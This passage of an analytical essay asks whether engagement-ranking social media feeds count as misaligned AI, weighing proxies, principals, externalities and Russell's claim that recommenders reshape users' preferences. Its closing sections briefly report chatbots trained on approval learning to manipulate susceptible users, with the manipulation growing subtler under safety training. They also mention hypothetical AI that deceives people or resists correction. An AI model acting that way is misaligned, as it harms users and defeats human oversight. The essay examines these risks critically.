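| New Mexico's ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults | The accounts the system may recommend |
| Hidden like counts | The social reward for posting |
| Time limits, night blocks and muted notifications | The length and timing of exposure |
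| Warnings and education | What users know |

By this test, the American remedies mostly limit exposure, which can still help a great deal. The top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users by time spent were on it for at least 290 minutes a day, and a two-hour limit would cut that by more than half. But a girl who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram, and usually feels worse afterwards, is already under the limit and would see the same posts in the same order.

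Time limits may also weaken the incentive to optimise for time spent. Once a teenager has reached two hours, a more absorbing feed can't gain Meta any more of her time that day. The incentive is unchanged for everyone below the limit, and Meta could try to earn more from each permitted minute by showing more ads or better-targeted ones. Google's experience suggests showing more ads could backfire, but Meta would learn this only if it measured the effect for long enough.

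## Whether this is misalignment of a deployed system

A judge can limit the hours teenagers spend on Instagram without deciding whether its ranking system is faulty or is doing what Meta wants. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a tweet quoted by the newsletter jasmi.news that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs." Stray and colleagues describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases of misalignment in recommender systems. Others think the word "misaligned" puts the blame in the wrong place, because a company that earns money from engagement chose the objective and got the result it wanted.

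### The argument and its weak points

The argument for calling an engagement-ranked feed misaligned has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system optimises a proxy, such as clicks or viewing time.
2. The proxy departs from a target, such as time the user is glad to have spent.
3. The system ought to serve that target.
4. The departure causes harm that the system's principal would not endorse.
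5. Therefore the system is misaligned.

The system as a whole selects for engagement, even if no component has engagement as its goal. The platform puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top, and engineers keep whichever version of the model does best in tests. An engineer might still deny that the system optimises clicks, because the model only minimises prediction error, and does that well, while staff set the weights, creators write the posts and users decide what to tap. Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, calls platforms complex systems in his essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, which suggests that no single part produces the outcome.

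Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe the underlying mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another. For example, a recommender predicts clicks when its designers hope to learn preferences. Similarly, software may predict a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses when the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement. If the radiologist was tired, a perfect prediction would reproduce any mistakes caused by tiredness.

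Every proxy departs from its target to some degree, so a claim of misalignment needs a threshold. A personalised feed is closer to what people want than a random one, and users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. But more recently, Stanford University (2026) reports that X's "For You" feed favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values over posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to engagement ranking, because people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

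That study covered 715 users and 19 values. Stanford HAI's *Your “For You” Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a browser extension the team built to re-rank feeds by users' stated values. One of the researchers warns that such a feed could do little more than echo people's tastes. Stated values are also a proxy for users' welfare, since a woman who values kindness may have good reason to read a cruel post about refugees, if only to answer it. The study shows that engagement and stated values diverge on X, but not which better reflects users' welfare.

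The third premise, that the system ought to serve the user's target, is an ethical claim that experiments cannot establish. A shop window arranged to sell more cakes is not misaligned, even if passers-by buy more than they meant to. Defenders of the premise can reply that platforms invite users to rely on them. X labels its feed "For You", and Meta describes the ads its model selects as more aligned with people's preferences. A financial adviser who earns commission still owes clients some regard for their interests, and a company that offers to choose for someone may owe something similar, though how much is an ethical and legal question.

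Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, two of the most committed advocates of work on recommender alignment, have conceded that the evidence of concrete harms is weak. Large experiments have found mostly small effects on polarisation and well-being. Cunningham (2023) explains why small effects in the experiments that academics ran with Meta don't rule out large effects across society. By his account, the experiments reduced one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 per cent for a month and a half, without changing what friends and family saw, and after Facebook had already cut back partisan content. He puts the aggregate effect at roughly 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which many experiments would miss, could correspond to 0.2 or 0.4 across society. Yet he also thinks, on other evidence, that social media has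 probably not contributed hugely to polarisation in the United States.

Harm is easier to show in narrower cases. Victims of scam ads, for example, lose money. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) cites evidence that short-video apps recommend more videos about extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders.

The argument also has a logical gap, because the party the system "ought to serve" may not be its "principal". If the target is the user's welfare but the principal is the platform, the platform may endorse or at least tolerate the harm, which would make the fourth premise false. If the user is the principal throughout, the argument may well be sound, but it shows only that the system is misaligned with the user.

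### User, advertiser, platform and public

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It is *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. Korinek and Balwit note that well-known definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want or to "human interests" without specifying which people are meant.

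Whether the system is misaligned with its users depends on the user, since Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems account for much of some people's use and very little of others'. Users are unusual principals because they never set the objective and can mostly only scroll past, dismiss a post or leave. Stray and colleagues observe that many of the problems ease when people state what they want, as in a search engine. The recommenders with the most troubling side effects tend to have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and autoplay.

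An advertiser wants sales that the ad caused, while the auction rewards a high chance of a sale after the ad. The system is therefore misaligned with many advertisers, but correcting this could make things worse for users by sending ads to whoever is easiest to sway. Suppose a company sells a useless sleep remedy. A regular customer has a 10 per cent chance of buying it with the ad and a 9 per cent chance without. A man lying awake at three in the morning has a 4 per cent chance with the ad and none without. A system that predicts purchases would show the ad to the regular customer, while one that predicts the ad's effect would show it to the sleepless man, because it raises his chance of buying by four percentage points rather than one.

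Platforms want to retain users in the long run and have seen engagement as the best way to do so, according to Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024). By this standard, a feed full of clickbait was misaligned with Facebook's goals, because Facebook found that people came back more often when it showed them less clickbait. Heavy ad loads were misaligned with Google's goals for a similar reason. Each company chose a different objective after seeing longer-term data. A feed that retains people but wastes their time is aligned with the platform's goals, unless the platform's owners also care about how users spend their time. Goals can also differ within a company, since a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's usage may defend a metric that long-term shareholders would drop.

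The public includes people who have never used the app. Stray and colleagues mention navigation software that sends drivers through quiet neighbourhoods, where residents have to put up with the traffic. People who don't use Facebook also have to live with the harsher campaigns that Polish and Spanish parties wrote for it. Economists call such uncompensated effects on others *externalities*. Korinek and Balwit argue that socially aligned systems would take externalities into account but not necessarily eliminate them, since the benefits may outweigh the harm.

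It is often unclear what the public wants, however. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible feeds:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engagement | Chronological | Bridging |
| B | Chronological | Bridging | Engagement |
| C | Bridging | Engagement | Chronological |

Groups A and C prefer the engagement feed to the chronological feed, A and B prefer the chronological feed to the bridging feed, and B and C prefer the bridging feed to the engagement feed. Each feed therefore loses to another by two groups to one, so majority voting does not give an engineer a target. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual rankings, except dictatorship, avoids all such difficulties.

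Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially misaligned only if it contradicts preferences on which society broadly agrees. A system that recommends teenagers to suspected groomers, or sends more scam ads to people who clicked on the last one, would be misaligned by this definition. But people disagree about how much anger a political feed should contain. Surveys of individual users don't resolve that disagreement, because a user may be content with a feed of attacks on the other party. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* argues that surveys and measures of well-being capture only individual values, so engineers who want a feed to respect a societal value have to model it directly.

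### Russell's predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the most ambitious claim in his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because this works better than simply showing people what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

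An invented example shows how making users more predictable could raise click rates. Each evening a man is in the mood for either gardening or politics, with equal probability, and clicks on 40 per cent of posts that fit his mood and on no others. The system can't tell which mood he is in, so it gets a click rate of 20 per cent whichever subject it shows. If it could make him want politics every evening, the rate would double to 40 per cent, even though he would enjoy each political post no more than before. Predictability alone doesn't raise the click rate, since a man who never clicks is also perfectly predictable, so Russell's argument works only if users are both predictable and keen to click.

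Russell described the evidence in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). It consisted of theoretical analysis and simulations, with an appeal to common sense for the claim that extreme users are more predictable. He said that secrecy at the companies made large-scale experiments impossible, but two days after he testified on 25 July 2023, Cunningham was analysing large experiments that academics had run with Meta. However, neither those experiments nor later ones with browser extensions tested Russell's hypothesis, because they didn't measure whether users' clicks became easier to predict.

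Sceptics had questioned the claim earlier. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, a question posted on an effective altruism forum in 2021, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so the reward for it may be too small to distinguish from noise, while showing people what they already click on brings a large, immediate gain. A system can also raise future clicks by introducing someone to a new video channel, which gives her information without changing what she wants. One reply points to a Facebook paper on choosing notifications by reinforcement learning. The paper shows a possible incentive on a real platform but does not show an effect on anyone's preferences.

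A commenter on another forum post, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, proposes, as a test, asking whether training would still produce a system that recommends extreme videos if they didn't make viewers more predictable. The commenter guesses that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. If so, a feed full of extreme posts is no evidence of Russell's mechanism, since a system that optimises only for the next click would choose the same posts.

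Much of Russell's case holds despite this doubt. A ranker with a badly chosen objective can still harm people by showing them whatever they will click on in the moment. But it would then be exploiting preferences they already have, which is less like the calculating system in *Human Compatible*, and engineers could fix it without having to account for long-term strategies.

### A technical fault or an institutional one

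Stray and colleagues treat recommenders as a practical example of the alignment problem because companies have already had to correct the objectives of running systems. They find that each correction follows the same three steps. Staff identify a harmful or valuable category, such as clickbait, make it measurable by having people label examples, and then adjust the training or ranking to show less or more of it. This approach suited clickbait because users disliked it and showing it hurt the platform.

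For harder cases, Stray and colleagues want the people affected to help set the objective. In their example, drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a volunteer food-delivery service each built a simple model of their own priorities, and the service matched deliveries by a vote among the models. The researchers reported that food was better distributed, and participants thought the new system was fairer. But the service had no advertisers, and everyone involved wanted the food delivered. A similar vote on Facebook's feed would have to include the company, which has a financial interest in the outcome and the power to ignore it.

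Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor start from that power. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses social media feeds as an example of an arms race, in which competition and slow regulation let companies neglect safety. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. The essay compares such races with those in American meatpacking and garment factories. Regulation ended those earlier races by making companies bear the costs of poor safety.

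They contrast feeds with self-driving cars, where the safest companies have tended to do best commercially. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to say what part a feed played in a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about the average effect. Society has also had more than a century to develop expectations about road safety.

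Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "misaligned" only when it acts against the intent of its developer or its user. If a feed keeps a woman scrolling after she has decided to stop, it acts against her intent, even if it fulfils Meta's, so their definition would count it as misaligned. They may not mind, since they care more about the remedy, and they think the main defences against harmful AI lie outside the model. That view still allows for changing a feed's objective, as Narayanan proposed in his testimony in New Mexico.

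Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, blames the business model more directly. In 2021 he told a Senate committee that the largest platforms make their money by leaving society "addicted, outraged, [and] polarized", according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee*. On this view the algorithm is aligned with its owner, whose interests are the problem. A forum post, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, asks whether alignment research was ever meant to do more than make AI serve the companies that control it. One commenter replies that even enthusiasts for capitalism don't generally think it is aligned with human values.

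But proxies can be harmful without advertising. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists and could download them. The researchers ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead appeared higher, attracted more listeners and extended their lead. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality, as judged by people who couldn't see the download counts, poorly predicted its popularity. Treating downloads as a sign of quality was enough to distort the ranking, even though nobody was selling attention.

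Lerman calls the general pattern *functional misalignment*, meaning that systems perform as designed but what they optimise diverges from what people value. The term is useful for cases like MusicLab, where no one acted in bad faith. It may be too gentle for Meta, because it leaves out whether the company knew about the divergence and what it did next.

### Three test cases

A service could keep the same ranking system but replace ads with a subscription. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, a user got a utility of 10 from a session of 5 items with no moreishness, and a utility of 1 from a session of 14 items with a moreishness of 0.9. A company paid by advertisers earns more from the 14-item session. A subscription company can charge at most what the session is worth to the user's reflective self. If each unit of utility is worth $1, that is $10 for the 5-item session and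 $1 for the 14-item session, so the company should prefer the shorter one.

After the switch to subscriptions, the existing ranker still shows 14 items, but the company now loses money on it. The ranker was aligned with its owner and has become misaligned without any change to its code, so alignment can't be a property of the code alone.

This case gives Harris some support, because the new owner has a reason to fix the ranker. That incentive is weaker in practice than in the model. Some people forget to cancel subscriptions they no longer want, and a company that can't measure satisfaction may return to the old proxy, viewing hours, to predict who will leave.

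In another case, an editor at the local paper chooses the headline "They're taking our park" herself, because she has noticed that angry headlines sell. Her readers feel the same anger as they would if software had picked it. Nobody would call this an AI failure, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the harm is an ordinary one. But the editor knows what she is doing and can explain it, and she prints one front page for everyone. A ranker can choose a different provocation for each of a million readers without anyone at the company seeing any of them.

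The editor may still be misaligned with her publisher. If he wants a sober newspaper but pays her by the click, they have what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which someone hired to serve another person's goals has reasons to pursue different ones. Korinek and Balwit see a deep similarity between this and AI alignment. The publisher can only change the editor's incentives, whereas an engineer can write the goal into the system, but in both cases a goal that is easy to state, such as clicks, can replace the intended one.

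The last case concerns the operator's knowledge. In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. The examples differ only in Mark's reaction. In one he is dismayed, so the objective was narrower than what he wanted and direct alignment has failed. In the other he finds out and doesn't change course, so the system is then doing what he wants and the failure is social.

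The five points that Facebook's ranking gave to angry reactions changed category in this way. The company may not have foreseen the effects when it chose the figure in 2017. Once its data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation in 2019, keeping the extra points was a decision, and Facebook kept them until 2020. Its staff disagreed during that period, so any date for when "Facebook" knew is somewhat arbitrary. The evidence about Meta's scam ads is stronger in this respect, because the documents include a figure for the revenue at stake.

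*OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company voiced these fears as it launched its own social media app, Sora. Foreseeing the risk can lead to better design, but a company that has named the risk can't later describe the harm as an unexpected side effect.

### A bad objective, a system's own goals, and misuse

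Calling a feed misaligned can suggest that it wants something. Korinek and Balwit speak of a system's goals whenever that helps predict what it will do, and a ranker has a goal in that sense, but engineers supplied it. A simple check for other goals is to change the objective and see whether the old behaviour persists. When Facebook dropped the points for anger, what users saw changed. A system with goals of its own might have gone on promoting anger, or stopped only while engineers were watching. There is no evidence of a deployed feed doing either.

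The simulated recommenders that learned to change users' tastes are an intermediate case. Nobody had planned this strategy, so the designers could have been surprised by it. But it produced the clicks they had asked for, and it would have served no purpose if they had asked for something else.

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. A fraudster who buys ads for a fake investment scheme is misusing Meta's system, and the system makes the misuse more effective because its objective leads it to show the ads to people who clicked on earlier scams. Misuse and misalignment need different remedies, since banning every fraudster wouldn't stop the feed from keeping people up too late, and giving the feed a better objective wouldn't stop fraudsters from trying to buy ads, though it might make it harder for them to reach the people most likely to respond. The high-interest loan that reaches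 people short of money involves no misuse if the lender is honest and asked to reach everyone.

### What carries over to more capable AI

Russell uses feeds as a warning about stronger systems. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum, he calls them an early example of the King Midas problem, in which an AI system pursues a badly specified, fixed objective. He notes that recommenders are "very simple algorithms", and that a more intelligent system could also acquire resources, try to stop people from interfering and deceive them about its intentions.

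Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because they expect organisations to catch badly specified systems before trusting them with anything important. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it.

The history of feeds counts against this argument. Engagement rankers passed their early tests because the tests measured engagement, and platforms then used them on billions of people. Facebook needed two years to see that its quality terms improved retention, even though it was looking for the effect and stood to gain from it. Harm to users or to politics is harder to measure and costs the company less. The robot's faults are obvious the first time it runs a red light, but a feed's faults may not show up in any test short enough for a company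 to wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where markets and regulators both fell short.

The comparison fails on control, because a feed doesn't resist correction. Meta's engineers can change its weights in an afternoon, and the obstacles have been managers' resistance, competitors' behaviour and free speech law. Someone who learned about AI risk only from feeds would conclude that the main task is to persuade companies to change their systems' objectives, and would be poorly prepared for a system that could itself work against the change.

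A feed's objective is also easier to know than a language model's. The weights in a ranking formula are written down, even if the public can't see them. Russell points out that developers train language models to imitate people and can't determine what goals the models have acquired. Critics who object to what a feed optimises already know roughly what that is, but they may first have to find out what a language model optimises.

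A chatbot trained on users' approval is the closest parallel to the feed. The essay on jasmi.news argues that flattering chatbots were inevitable for the same reason as addictive feeds, because people reward what pleases them and companies are happy to supply it. It describes "psychological dependence" as another name for user retention. "Inevitable" is too strong, since developers can train against flattery and have reasons to do so. But the models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate susceptible users. In some settings, further safety training made the manipulation subtler instead of removing it, a difficulty Facebook never had with its points for angry reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* found smaller shifts towards misleading claims in models trained to persuade.
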